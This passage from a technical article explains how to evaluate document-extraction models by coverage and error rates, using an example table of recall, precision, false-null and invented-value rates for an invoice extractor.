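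Another option is to fix the error rate and compare coverage. *BatteryLake* (2026), which extracts facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers, defines its goal as the highest coverage that keeps errors among returned values within a limit. Neither comparison is possible without confidence scores. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's results, for example, Gemini 3 Flash misses fewer clauses than Llama but invents more, and the results don't show which would be better if both were equally cautious.

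### A table for the release decision

The table below gives example results for an invoice extractor on 1,000 fully checked invoices. Recall and the false-null rate are shares of the invoices that contain the field, and the invented-value rate is a share of those that lack it.

| Field | Prevalence | Recall | Grounded precision | False-null rate | Invented-value rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 95% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 0.9% (9/950) | 4.0% (2/50) |
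| Due date | 70% | 95.0% | 89.1% | 2.0% (14/700) | 20.0% (60/300) |
| Purchase order number | 60% | 80.0% | 96.8% | 18.0% (108/600) | 1.0% (4/400) |
| Discount | 10% | 52.0% | 81.3% | 45.0% (45/100) | 1.0% (9/900) |
| All four fields | 59% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 7.5% (176/2,350) | 4.5% (75/1,650) |

The extractor leaves out almost half of the discounts and invents a due date on a fifth of the invoices without one, even though the last row looks acceptable. The purchase order number has high precision and a low invented-value rate, so a report limited to those two columns would miss the field's 108 false nulls. The counts also show which rates are uncertain. Two invented totals out of 50 are too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 10% rate.

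In an extreme case from Tekin's test, the model returned nothing for source code escrow because no example was available for setting that field's threshold. The field's invented-value rate was zero, but the model missed the clause in the one contract that had it.

For lists, the table needs a row that counts records. Results for long documents and for the starting model each need a separate table. The starting model's results show whether a false-null rate of 18% was already there before training or rose from, say, 3%.
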